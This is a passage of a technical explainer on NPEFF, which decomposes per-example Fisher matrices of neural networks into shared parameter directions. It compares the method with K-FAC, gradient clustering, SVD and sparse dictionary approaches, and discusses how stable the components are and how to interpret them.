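| Rows kept out of 64 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the full decomposition | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

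Reducing 64 rows to four changes the result about as much as changing the random seed, which gave a score of 0.88. The main experiments kept four of eight rows for CLINC150 and four of sixteen for TriviaQA.

It also helps to compute more rows than will be stored. Reducing 64 rows to one by SVD gives a score of 0.75, compared with 0.51 for a single random projection of the outputs, which takes up the same space. The SVD row requires 64 backward passes, though, so this is only worth doing when storage is more limited than compute.

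### Projecting the parameters

Even four rows are too many if each has 360 million entries. The 2026 version of NPEFF shortens them with a random projection, and this is separate from the projection over outputs that it uses to compute the factor. For each number in the shortened row, the program:

1. divides the parameters into blocks of equal size;
2. picks one parameter at random from each block;
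3. adds up the slopes of the chosen parameters, each with a random plus or minus sign.

Matena and Raffel set the block size so that each parameter contributes to an average of 32 numbers in the shortened row. With rows of length 16,192, each block has 506 parameters, so every number in the row combines more than half a million slopes. Storing the projection matrix would take 32 times as much space as the model, so the program regenerates the matrix's entries from a random seed whenever it needs them.

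The norm and similarity formulas use only the inner products between rows, which the projection roughly preserves. Matena and Raffel prove that if these inner products were preserved exactly, every step of their decomposition would give the same result with or without the projection.

For CLINC150, four rows of 16,192 numbers come to 64,768 per example. The 2023 method kept 65,536 entries, plus a record of their positions, so the two methods use almost the same space. But every parameter contributes to the projection, so it doesn't depend on a few parameters holding most of the information. The projected factors for all 23,700 requests fit on one graphics card, and the decomposition used 6.4 GiB of memory at its peak.

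Matena and Raffel repeated the SST2 decomposition with six row lengths to find out how short the rows could be. They again counted the components whose top examples share a prediction or a correct label.

| Projected length | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 16,192 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction (%) | 65.4 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Same label, not same prediction (%) | 13.7 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 14.6 |

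The results are flat for projection lengths of 1,024 and above, and only slightly worse at 128. This is less surprising given that the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the square of the cosine similarity between their directions. After projection to length 128, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 instead of zero, so the similarity of their matrices is only about 0.008.

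The plateau may not hold for harder tasks. SST2 has two outputs, so each matrix contains a single direction, the simplest possible case. The percentages also measure how consistent the top examples are, so two decompositions could have the same percentages but different components.

Projection makes attribution harder because the entries of the shortened vector no longer correspond to individual parameters, so the components found from them aren't parameter directions. Recovering a parameter direction takes a further reconstruction step, which works only if the direction is sparse. Projection also wouldn't have suited the diagonal variant, because its random signs would introduce negative entries into a list of non-negative sensitivities.

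### Kronecker factors as a middle course

Most layers of a network multiply an input vector a by a matrix of weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for those weights on one example is a Kronecker product, a ⊗ e, where e is the error signal that the backward pass brings to the layer. *The Geometry of Updates*, a 2026 work on Fisher matrices, starts from this fact. The Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, so 2,000 numbers determine the gradient for all one million weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

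Martens and Grosse built K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) on this structure in 2015, to speed up training. Grosse and Martens extended it to image networks in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016). For each layer, K-FAC makes the approximation

E[ aaᵀ ⊗ eeᵀ ] ≈ E[ aaᵀ ] ⊗ E[ eeᵀ ]

K-FAC replaces the average of the products with a product of two averages, which would be exact if the layer's inputs and errors were independent. It also ignores interactions between layers. This shrinks the example layer's million-by-million block to two matrices with a million entries each, which together are twice the size of the diagonal. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes such matrices as requiring little storage and computation. They are also easy to invert because this requires only the inverses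 of the two small factors, as in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024). Easy inversion matters for optimisation and for some methods of weight editing, but NPEFF doesn't invert its matrices.

K-FAC's independence assumption can fail badly. With weights (2.3, −2.3), the two-weight model gives both classes equal probability on the input (1, 1) and gives one class 99% probability on (1, −1). Its average Fisher matrix over the two inputs has 0.13 on the diagonal and 0.12 off it. K-FAC averages the inputs and the errors separately, which gives 0.13 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, the same as the diagonal representation. For the change (0.2, −0.2), K-FAC predicts an average divergence of 0.0052, about 13 times the 0.0004 that the full matrix gives. K-FAC's estimate is so far off because the size of the error signal depends on the input.

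K-FAC's factorisation can be exact for a single example. If a layer processes its input only once, that input a is the same for all the outputs, so the layer's block of F(x) is exactly aaᵀ ⊗ E[eeᵀ]. In a language model, each layer runs once for every token, and the gradient is a sum of Kronecker products, one per token. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) extends K-FAC to layers that reuse their weights, but like K-FAC it replaces the sum of products with a product of two sums. For a long prompt, even one example's matrix is therefore approximate. A low-rank factor avoids this approximation and keeps the interactions between layers, which matter if a behaviour depends on several layers together.

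### Leaving some parameters out

Excluding some parameters from the start makes either representation smaller. Matena and Raffel exclude the embeddings and the normalisation parameters, following earlier work on gradient clustering. This probably also changes which predictions look alike. If the embeddings were included, two questions that share a rare word would look more alike, because both predictions are sensitive to that word's embedding. Some of their similarity would then reflect vocabulary rather than the processing that follows.

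The exclusion also means that the reduced matrix cannot capture a prediction's heavy dependence on how the model represents one word, or on a normalisation parameter that rescales part of a layer's activity. Matena and Raffel leave other choices of parameters to future work, so it isn't known how much their components depend on this choice.

In the table below, n is the number of parameters, r the number of outputs or output projections, k the number of rows kept after SVD, and d the projected length.

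| Representation | Numbers stored per example | What it loses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | n | All interactions between parameters | Ranking single parameters, for example to choose which ones to train |
| Full low-rank factor | r × n | Nothing, if it covers every output | Small models with few outputs and few examples |
| Factor shortened by SVD | k × n | The weakest directions | Confident predictions, or many outputs with a few strong directions |
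| Factor with projected parameters | r × d, or k × d after SVD | The identity of single parameters, and some precision in inner products | Comparing or decomposing thousands of predictions |
| Largest entries of the factor | The chosen entries and their positions | Whatever is spread over many small entries | Models in which a few parameters hold most of the sensitivity |
| Kronecker factors | About 2n for square layers | Interactions between layers, and the link between a layer's inputs and errors | Dataset averages, especially where a method needs the inverse |

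## Finding parameter directions shared by many predictions

NPEFF takes the stored factors of thousands of predictions and looks for a much smaller set of parameter directions that accounts for most of their sensitivity. On CLINC150, Matena and Raffel describe 23,700 matrices with 512 directions. If i numbers the examples and j the components, the approximation is

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

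F(xᵢ) here is the matrix after rescaling to a Frobenius norm of 1. The pseudo-Fisher vector hⱼ is the parameter direction of component j, and it is the same for all examples. The coefficient Wᵢⱼ measures how much of that component example i contains. The program chooses the directions and the coefficients together to minimise the total squared error:

Σᵢ ‖ F(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ ‖²

An example whose coefficients are all zero has an error of 1, so an error of 1 means the components explain nothing about that example.

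Putting the approximation into the KL formula gives the coefficients a meaning. For a parameter change δ, the predicted divergence on example i is

(αᵢ/2) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (hⱼ·δ)²

where αᵢ is the norm of the matrix before rescaling. Each component adds its own share to the divergence. This is the main reason for requiring non-negative coefficients: if a component had a negative one, a change that moved only along that component would get a negative predicted KL divergence, which is impossible.

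Each part has rank one so that it corresponds to a single direction. A part of rank two would span a plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane would describe it equally well. Even with rank one, the sign and length of hⱼ are arbitrary. The vectors hⱼ and −hⱼ give the same matrix, and doubling hⱼ has no effect if its coefficients are divided by four.

### Three predictions and two directions

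Take a model with two weights and the perpendicular directions a = (1, 1)/√2 and b = (1, −1)/√2. Suppose three predictions have the rescaled matrices aaᵀ, bbᵀ and I/√2, where I is the identity matrix. The first two come from the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) of the logistic model. The third has rank two, which requires at least three possible outputs. It arises, for instance, when three answers are equally likely and their log-probability gradients have equal lengths and point 120 degrees apart.

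Since aaᵀ + bbᵀ = I, the third matrix equals 0.707aaᵀ + 0.707bbᵀ. Two components therefore fit all three predictions without error.

| Matrix | NPEFF coefficients for a and b | Clustering into two groups | Diagonal, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaᵀ | (1, 0) | Group a | (0.707, 0.707) |
| bbᵀ | (0, 1) | Group b | (0.707, 0.707) |
| I/√2 | (0.707, 0.707) | Group a or group b | (0.707, 0.707) |

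Clustering has to put the third prediction in one group, which loses its connection to the other. Allowing a third group doesn't help much, because the prediction would then be alone in its group and look unrelated to both of the others. The diagonals don't help here because they are identical for all three predictions.

The example also shows a possible problem with signed coefficients. Given the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and b, a program could describe the first prediction exactly as the first two components minus the third, because I − bbᵀ = aaᵀ. This description would use b even though the prediction is not sensitive to b.

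### The algorithm

In the 2026 version, the program goes through these steps:

1. Rescale every per-example Fisher matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1.
2. Draw random coefficients between 0 and 1 and short random directions.
3. Hold the coefficients fixed and train only the directions, for 1,000 steps.
4. For another 3,000 steps, alternate between updating the coefficients and moving the directions one step.

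In their 2023 preprint, Matena and Raffel report that early runs without rescaling produced components devoted to a few outlying examples. They suspected that these examples had very large matrices. This is plausible because the logistic model's matrix is about 25 times larger when the model is undecided than when it is 99% sure. The objective squares the errors, so without rescaling the undecided example would count more than 600 times as much.

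The coefficient update multiplies each coefficient by a ratio:

Wᵢⱼ ← Wᵢⱼ × ⟨F(xᵢ), hⱼhⱼᵀ⟩ / ⟨F̂ᵢ, hⱼhⱼᵀ⟩

F̂ᵢ is the current approximation of F(xᵢ). If the prediction is more sensitive to changes along hⱼ than F̂ᵢ indicates, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows. Both inner products are non-negative, so a coefficient that starts positive never turns negative. The program doesn't need to write out any large matrix, because the numerator equals ‖G(xᵢ)hⱼ‖² and the denominator equals Σₖ Wᵢₖ(hₖ·hⱼ)².

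The directions follow ordinary gradient descent with a small fixed step size η:

hⱼ ← hⱼ + 4η Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ ( F(xᵢ) − F̂ᵢ ) hⱼ

Each example pulls the direction towards whatever the approximation still lacks, with a force proportional to its coefficient.

### Why the directions have to go first

Matena and Raffel found step 3 crucial. Without it, the coefficients tend to collapse to zero and stay there.

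A case with one example and one component shows how this happens. Let the example's matrix be aaᵀ, let h be a random direction of length 1, and let the coefficient start at 0.5. The update replaces the coefficient with (a·h)², whatever its previous value. In 16,192 dimensions, the length that Matena and Raffel use for projected rows, (a·h)² is typically about 0.00006 for a random h, so the first update cuts the coefficient from 0.5 to about that value. The example's pull on h is proportional to the coefficient, so it becomes about 8,000 times weaker, and h hardly moves from its random starting direction. A coefficient that reaches exactly zero stays there, because later updates only multiply it.

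The coefficient collapses because shrinking it reduces the error. The starting error in this case is 1.25, which is higher than the error would be with a coefficient of zero. If the coefficient stays at 0.5 for a while, gradient descent has time to turn h towards a, and (a·h)² is no longer tiny by the first coefficient update.

Matena and Raffel argue that the coefficient update never raises the total error, that a small enough gradient step shouldn't either, and that the error can't go below zero. The error should therefore level off, as it did in their runs, but they don't prove that the full procedure converges. Because the problem is not convex, different starting points may lead to different solutions.

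With diagonal matrices, the objective becomes ordinary non-negative matrix factorization. The data form a table with one row per example and one column per parameter, which is approximated by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. The diagonal variant in the 2023 preprint worked this way. NPEFF's coefficient update comes from a standard algorithm for this problem, published by Lee and Seung in 1999, that updates both tables by multiplying their entries by positive ratios. This kind of update wouldn't work for NPEFF's directions, because multiplying by a positive ratio never changes an entry's sign, and a and b differ only in a sign.

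### Which directions the data can identify

Suppose the dataset contains only predictions of the third kind, with the matrix I/√2. The directions a and b still fit it exactly, but so does any other perpendicular pair, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). A different random start would therefore probably give different components.

Adding a single prediction with the matrix aaᵀ determines both directions. A change along b has no effect on this prediction, so in an exact fit the components' contributions to that effect must add up to zero. None of the contributions is negative, so each must be zero, and every component that the prediction uses must point along a. Once a is fixed, b is the only second direction that completes I/√2. Predictions that depend on only one factor are therefore useful because they fix directions that mixed predictions leave open.

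In the 2023 preprint, Matena and Raffel said that their low-rank decomposition was new as far as they knew. In the 2026 version, they identify it as a variant of INDSCAL (individual differences in multidimensional scaling), which Carroll and Chang introduced in 1970. The original INDSCAL explained a collection of distance matrices using the same dimensions, weighted differently for each matrix. NPEFF uses predictions in place of these matrices and requires the weights to be non-negative.

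Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, review when such a decomposition has only one solution, apart from the order and scale of its parts. The best-known condition comes from Kruskal and uses the "k-rank" of a matrix, the largest number k such that any k of its columns are linearly independent. For R components, it requires

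2k(H) + k(W) ≥ 2R + 2

where the columns of H are the directions and the columns of W hold the coefficients. Kruskal's theorem covers decompositions without the symmetry of hⱼhⱼᵀ, but *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) shows that such conditions carry over to the symmetric case. Non-negativity can only rule out further solutions.

The three-matrix example meets the condition with equality, since both k-ranks are 2 and both sides equal 6. With only I/√2 in the data, W has a single row, its k-rank drops to 1, and the left side drops to 5. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the solution can still be unique when the condition fails, but here there are several solutions. The same ambiguity arises in a large dataset if two components always occur in the same proportion, because the data then contain only their fixed mixture.

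For directions and coefficients drawn at random, Kruskal's condition almost always holds if there are at least two matrices and no more components than rows in each matrix. NPEFF is well within this limit, with 512 components and 16,192 dimensions on SST2. But the theorem assumes an exact fit. NPEFF's fits leave much of each matrix unexplained, so the theorem can't guarantee that two runs will find the same components.

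### When two factors share one gradient

A prediction with two outputs has a rank-one matrix, and the argument about aaᵀ applies to every such matrix. Only a component along the prediction's own gradient can fit it exactly. If two factors both contribute to the gradient, so that it points along g = (a + b)/√2, then

ggᵀ = ½( aaᵀ + bbᵀ + abᵀ + baᵀ )

No combination of aaᵀ and bbᵀ can reproduce the last two terms. The best coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, which correctly show that both factors are present, but the squared error is 0.5. For k perpendicular factors of equal strength, the error is 1 − 1/k. NPEFF can remove the error by using a component to represent the mixture itself, which may well fit better if the mixture is common enough.

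On SST2, where all the matrices have rank one, components that fit the matrices better can separate the factors less cleanly. A low error therefore doesn't show that the components are the simplest ones, and a high error doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Gradient clustering

Before NPEFF, researchers looked for shared processing by grouping examples with similar gradients. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn many separate skills, which they called quanta. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients for that module's parameters should be similar, and parameters elsewhere should matter little.

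Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside the embeddings, predicted correctly with a probability above about 0.9. They computed the gradient of the loss for each token and scaled it to length 1. They then converted the cosine similarity of each pair of gradients into a similarity based on their angle. Spectral clustering, which needs only these pairwise similarities, sorted the predictions into 400 groups. In some groups, the predictions shared a rule, such as continuing a numerical sequence, and not just an output.

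The method assigns each prediction to exactly one group, so it assumes that a single skill determines each prediction. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a prediction monogenic if one skill determines it and polygenic if several do. When they followed single tokens across models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than in one jump. They take this as a sign that most predictions are polygenic, provided that skills are separate units at all.

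Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They grouped predictions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model by its activations, its gradients or both, and then traced which internal features produced the predictions in a group. Both groups they present in detail combined distinct mechanisms. In one, the model continued sequences partly through general features for succession and partly through narrow features that recognise a repeated pattern, such as "A3" followed later by another "A". In the other, it had two ways of predicting "to" as the next word. Two groups are a small sample, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating such groups an open problem, but the examples show that similar gradients don't guarantee a single mechanism.

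Clustering works well when the data fall into separate groups. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) clustered training examples written by several "teacher" models, and the clusters matched the teachers with an F1 score of 98.7%. Each example had exactly one teacher, so the data met clustering's assumption that each example belongs to one group, an assumption that is doubtful for skills.

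Matena and Raffel use gradient clustering as a baseline for NPEFF and treat the centre of each cluster as its parameter direction. Clustering takes about a second on CLINC150 once the gradients are available. But if most examples in a cluster also depend on a second factor, that factor becomes part of the centre, whereas NPEFF can in principle assign it to its own component.

### Singular vectors and G-NPEFF

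Another baseline stacks the gradients as rows of a matrix and applies the SVD. This writes each gradient as a weighted sum of shared directions, so an example can depend on several of them. But the SVD requires the directions to be perpendicular and allows negative coefficients.

Suppose that half the gradients are (1, 0) and the other half are (1, 1)/√2, 45 degrees away. The SVD's strongest direction lies halfway between them, and its second is perpendicular to the first. Every gradient has a coefficient of 0.92 on the first direction, while the coefficient on the second is 0.38 for one half and −0.38 for the other. The first direction therefore represents what the examples have in common and the second how they differ, but neither matches an original direction. An exact NPEFF fit with two components must recover both original directions. Matena and Raffel likewise suggest that the SVD captures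 broad patterns of variation rather than specific factors.

G-NPEFF runs the NPEFF algorithm on the predicted output's gradient alone. Its decomposition of CLINC150 took 160 seconds, compared with 649 for the full version. In the three-matrix example, G-NPEFF would replace I/√2 with a rank-one matrix. If the gradient for the predicted output pointed along a, the third prediction would look identical to the first, and its sensitivity to b would not show.

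### Sparse dictionaries of gradients

Sparse dictionary learning is another way to decompose gradients. It learns a set of shared directions, called a dictionary, and describes each example's gradient using only a few of them. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) used it to find out what a language model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, had learned from 5,000 instructions and responses. Rosser fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so the gradients cover only the 2.2 million added parameters.

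For each document, Rosser computes the gradient of the training loss and expresses it along the main directions of the dataset Fisher matrix, as approximated by EKFAC, a refinement of K-FAC. Rosser keeps the 50 strongest directions in each of 136 modules, which gives a vector of 6,800 numbers. Each number is divided by the square root of the Fisher value in its direction, because a few directions to which the model is very sensitive would otherwise dominate the result. The inner product of two of these vectors is the inner product of the gradients weighted by the inverse Fisher matrix, apart from the omitted directions and a small stabilising constant. Jaakkola and Haussler's Fisher kernel compares two examples in the same way.

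After scaling each vector ĝᵢ to length 1, the program fits

ĝᵢ ≈ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ dⱼ

with a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients cᵢⱼ to zero. The directions dⱼ are the "atoms". This model is linear in the gradient, so it can represent the mixture (a + b)/√2 exactly, with a coefficient of 0.707 on each direction. NPEFF's error for the same mixture was 0.5.

The linear model has disadvantages too. Its coefficients can be positive or negative, and the sign of an atom is arbitrary. In the two-weight logistic model, "yes" and "no" have opposite gradients on the same input, so the coefficient's sign depends on which answer is in the training data. Rosser's gradients come from the actual response in each document, so they have the same limits as the correct-label gradient.

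The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. At 0.01, the median atom was active on about 2,500 of the 5,000 documents and blended unrelated patterns. At 0.1, it was active on about 100. At 1.0, all the coefficients were zero, as expected with the usual form of the penalty, because the inner product of a vector and an atom can't exceed 1 when both have length 1.

Rosser scores each atom by its coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of its top 20 documents. At the best of the three settings, 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5 and 43 scored above 0.1. A score of 0.1 is far above chance, because two random directions in 2.2 million dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.0007. Rosser describes most of the 457 atoms below 0.1 as noise or overly broad mixtures. The most coherent atoms correspond to formulaic tasks such as short factual questions,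 grammar correction and simple arithmetic.

Two other recent works have related aims. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Trzciński and Deja (2026) decompose the gradients of image-generating diffusion models with sparse autoencoders and with principal component analysis, which is closely related to the SVD. They take the gradients with respect to the model's conditioning input, which represents the text prompt, so the results are not parameter directions. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) is closer to the methods that decompose the parameters themselves.

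### How many components to use

The user has to choose the number of components in advance. In the 2026 version, Matena and Raffel use 512 for SST2 and CLINC150 and 2,048 for Yahoo Answers and TriviaQA. To test the choice, they learned directions from one half of the data, froze them, and fitted only the coefficients on the other half. The table gives the average squared error per example.

| Components | SST2, first half | SST2, second half | CLINC150, first half | CLINC150, second half |
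|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 1,024 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2,048 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The error on the second half is still falling at 2,048 components, so the extra directions generalize to new examples. The gap between the halves keeps growing, which shows that some of the improvement is specific to the training examples. The error doesn't level off at any point that would suggest a natural number of components.

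An error of 0.53 is less bad than it sounds, because the squared error rises quickly with the angle between a component and the gradient. For a rank-one matrix with a single matching component, the squared error is 1 minus the fourth power of the cosine of that angle, so a component 34 degrees from the gradient, with a cosine of 0.83, already gives an error of 0.53. Still, 2,048 components leave about a third of the squared norm of the SST2 matrices unexplained, and some of that could be processing that only a few examples share.

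Matena and Raffel conclude that the choice of how many components to use depends mainly on how fine a description the user wants, because components tend to split as their number grows. They matched each component of a larger decomposition to the component of a smaller one with the most similar coefficients. When the top 16 examples of a component in the smaller decomposition all had the same prediction, on average 85.9% of its matching components had that prediction too on SST2, and 47.1% did on CLINC150.

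Both figures are above chance, since only about 70% of components on SST2 and about a fifth on CLINC150 have a uniform prediction. But the matching assigns every fine component to a coarse one, however weak the resemblance, so it can't show that each fine component is part of its match. On CLINC150, only 26.1% of fine components kept their coarse match's prediction when the number of components increased from 32 to 128, compared with 68.8% from 256 to 512. Matena and Raffel suggest that some coarse components cover several predictions and look uniform only in their top examples.

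Rosser's atoms show something similar within a single dictionary. Of the 50 most coherent atoms, three are for grammar correction and five are for code generation. Rosser suggests that the grammar atoms may correspond to different levels of sentence complexity, and the code atoms to different families of programming languages.

The 2023 preprint describes another way to get more detail about a small dataset of special interest. The user freezes the components learned from a large general dataset and trains a few additional ones on the small dataset. The frozen components account for the general processing, so the new ones can capture what is specific to the small dataset.

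Training length also affects which components the method finds. On CLINC150, stopping each stage once progress slowed cut the run from 649 seconds to 18 and raised the total error by only 7%. The share of components whose top examples have the same prediction fell from 22.7% to 18.0%, but the share with a common correct label and no common prediction fell by more than half, from 21.3% to 10.0%. Matena and Raffel explain that the algorithm finds dominant factors first because they make up more of the error. A user who watches only the error could stop before the less obvious components have formed.

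### Whether another run finds the same components

Matena and Raffel repeated the decomposition with five random seeds. For each pair of runs, they matched the components one to one to maximize total similarity, then averaged the cosine similarity of the matched components. They did this once for the coefficients and once for the directions.

| Components | SST2, coefficients | SST2, directions | CLINC150, coefficients | CLINC150, directions |
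|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The directions are more stable than the coefficients in every case, probably because many directions in a large decomposition lie close together. A small shift in one direction can move an example's weight to a neighbouring one, which changes the coefficients much more than the directions. Having many neighbouring directions also makes it easier to find a good match in another run, so the scores for directions may somewhat overstate how stable they are.

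Stability falls much faster on SST2 than on CLINC150. Matena and Raffel suggest that SST2, the simpler task, has fewer major factors, so additional components pick up minor and noisier ones. SST2's rank-one matrices may also contribute. They force the algorithm to compromise between separate factors and their mixtures, and different starting points could lead to different compromises.

With 512 components on SST2, a component's direction is fairly reproducible, but its top examples may change noticeably between runs. Explaining a single prediction by its coefficients is therefore more reliable with components that recur when the decomposition is repeated with several seeds.

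## Working out what a component stands for

A component that turns up under several random seeds is still only a vector and a column of coefficients. To find out what it represents, a researcher has to look at examples:

1. Rank the examples by their coefficient for the component.
2. Read the ones at the top and write down what they have in common.
3. Edit some of them, write new ones, and check whether the coefficients change as the description predicts.

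The third step needs coefficients for inputs that were not part of the decomposition. The program computes them by holding the directions fixed and running only the coefficient update.

A reader who looks at only the few highest-ranked examples may give a component too narrow a name. In their 2023 preprint, Matena and Raffel show two components of an image classifier. The eight photographs with the highest coefficients are all school buses for one component and all zebras for the other. But the top 32 also include other yellow vehicles for the first component, and striped fish, lizards and molluscs for the second.

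A prediction can be sensitive to a component's direction even when that component's coefficient is zero. The program fits all of an input's coefficients together, so a component can get a zero because other components already fit the input's matrix. Suppose two components have directions h₁ and h₂ of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and a new input has the matrix h₂h₂ᵀ. The second component fits this matrix exactly, so the coefficients are 0 and 1. But a small change along h₁ still has 64% of the effect on this prediction that an equal change along h₂ has.

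### Ratings by people and a language model

In the 2023 preprint, Matena and Raffel judged for themselves that most components had a recognisable theme. The 2026 version adds a controlled evaluation on Yahoo Answers Topics and TriviaQA. For each task, Matena and Raffel prepared 50 groups containing the top five distinct examples of a component and 50 groups of five random examples. Two people and Gemini 3 Thinking, a language model from Google, answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the examples in each group had a common theme, and described any theme they found. "Maybe" counted as "yes".

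| | Yahoo Answers Topics | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| People: component groups with a theme | 78% | 90% |
| People: random groups with a theme | 3% | 1% |
| People: same answer from both raters | 89% | 93% |
| Gemini: component groups with a theme | 96% | 88% |
| Gemini: random groups with a theme | 0% | 0% |

People clearly see something in the component groups that they don't see in the random ones. Gemini gave similar ratings for a second model, GPT2 Medium, on Yahoo Answers. It found themes in 92% of the component groups and none of the random ones. The samples are small, though. With 50 components sampled out of 2,048, the 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

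The agreement figures overstate how well the two raters agreed on the components, because they include the random groups, where almost every answer is "no". The percentages imply that the raters disagreed on 8 or 10 of the 50 component groups for Yahoo Answers and on 6 for TriviaQA, so they agreed on 80–84% and 88%. Two raters who said "yes" as often as these two, but at random, would have agreed on 66% and 82%. The raters' agreement on which components have a theme is therefore modest, especially on TriviaQA. The figures also compare only the yes-or-no answers, so two raters who wrote down different themes would still count as agreeing.

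Random groups are also an easy control to beat, because five questions picked at random from a large collection rarely have anything in common. A component can pass by collecting near-copies of the same question. One TriviaQA component that Matena and Raffel print has the same question about Upminster and Wimbledon twice in its top five, once with a space before the question mark. A method that grouped questions by their wording, without looking at the network, might do just as well in this evaluation.

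Some components have no obvious theme. The top questions for one Yahoo Answers component are about making a paper aeroplane, what to do if someone killed your dog, David Blaine's levitation trick and how to stop your mother watching soap operas. They may share a casual way of asking.

### Component 20: praise for film-makers

Matena and Raffel went through all three steps for two components. The first is component 20 of the SST2 decomposition. Its top 128 film reviews mostly praise a director's or an actor's work, and 106 of them mention a person by name. The model predicted "positive" for all 128 and was correct for 121.

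To test this description, Matena and Raffel had a faster version of Gemini rewrite the 128 reviews in two ways.

| Version of the reviews | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 |
| Names removed | 0.094 |
| Sentiment reversed | 0.014 |

Reversing the sentiment removes almost all of the coefficient. Taking out the names removes about half, so a name helps but isn't essential. So far, "praise for someone's work on a film" looks like a good label for the component.

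Some new reviews written to fit the component's name had a coefficient of exactly zero, including ones that praise Tarantino's dialogue, Peele's direction and a performance by Streep. A review praising an unnamed actress also scored zero, but its opening, "combining grace with grit, her multifaceted performance showcases incredible range", scored 0.120 on its own. The rest of the sentence praises her too, so adding more of the supposed theme reduced the coefficient to zero.

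Matena and Raffel suggest that some reviews praising a film-maker score zero because they lack a further property the component needs, or because other processing takes over. In either case, the name is too broad. The top examples show that inputs with high coefficients usually contain praise for a film-maker, but not that such praise usually gives a high coefficient, because reviews that fit the name but score zero never appear at the top of the ranking. To find these, a researcher has to collect inputs that fit the name and then look up their coefficients. Matena and Raffel printed the zero-scoring reviews as counterexamples, so those reviews don't show how often the name fails.

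### Component 1040: favourite things

The second case study is more successful. It found that component 1040 depends mainly on the phrase used to ask about someone's favourite thing. The component's top examples, from Yahoo Answers, are about entertainment, such as a favourite Coldplay song or Batman film. But when Matena and Raffel wrote similar questions about cities, animals, file formats, numbers and memories, those all had nonzero coefficients too, though generally lower ones.

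They then replaced the word "favorite" in the top 128 questions:

| Wording | Average coefficient |
|---|---|
| favorite | 0.259 |
| most favorite | 0.236 |
| least favorite | 0.196 |
| preferred | 0.109 |

Replacing "favorite" with "least favorite" reverses the meaning of the question but has little effect on the coefficient, while "preferred" keeps the meaning and cuts the coefficient by more than half. The first result makes sense for a model that has to identify the topic, because a question about your least favorite song is still about music. The exact form of the word also matters. A question about a favorite Coldplay song scored 0.569 as written, 0.390 with "fav" and 0.330 with the British spelling, "favourite".

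Most of the top questions for component 1040 include a qualifier, such as "Coldplay" in a question about a favourite Coldplay song. Many questions without one, including "What is your favorite song?", have a coefficient of zero. In this case Matena and Raffel identified the competing components, 207 and 2037, which both specialise in versions of the plain question. When they added a qualifier to some of the zero-scoring questions, the coefficient for component 1040 became nonzero.

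An accurate name for component 1040 would therefore be something like "questions about a favourite thing that components 207 and 2037 don't already cover". This name depends on the whole decomposition as well as the network, because a decomposition with fewer components might merge the three, and one with a different random seed might divide the questions between them differently.

### Neuron 221 and the missing control

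Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem with top examples before NPEFF existed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the final layer of a language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a dataset of online questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone suggested a clear name for the neuron, but the three names were unrelated. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

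Bolukbasi and colleagues also included a control that the NPEFF ratings lack. They showed annotators the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions in the same space, along with 29 random sets of sentences. The annotators did not know which sets came from the top of a ranking. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. By this measure, the neurons were no more meaningful than the random directions.

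Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that the model places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are then often neighbours, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. The researchers did not conclude that all directions are meaningless, because along some neurons' directions the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily in all four datasets.

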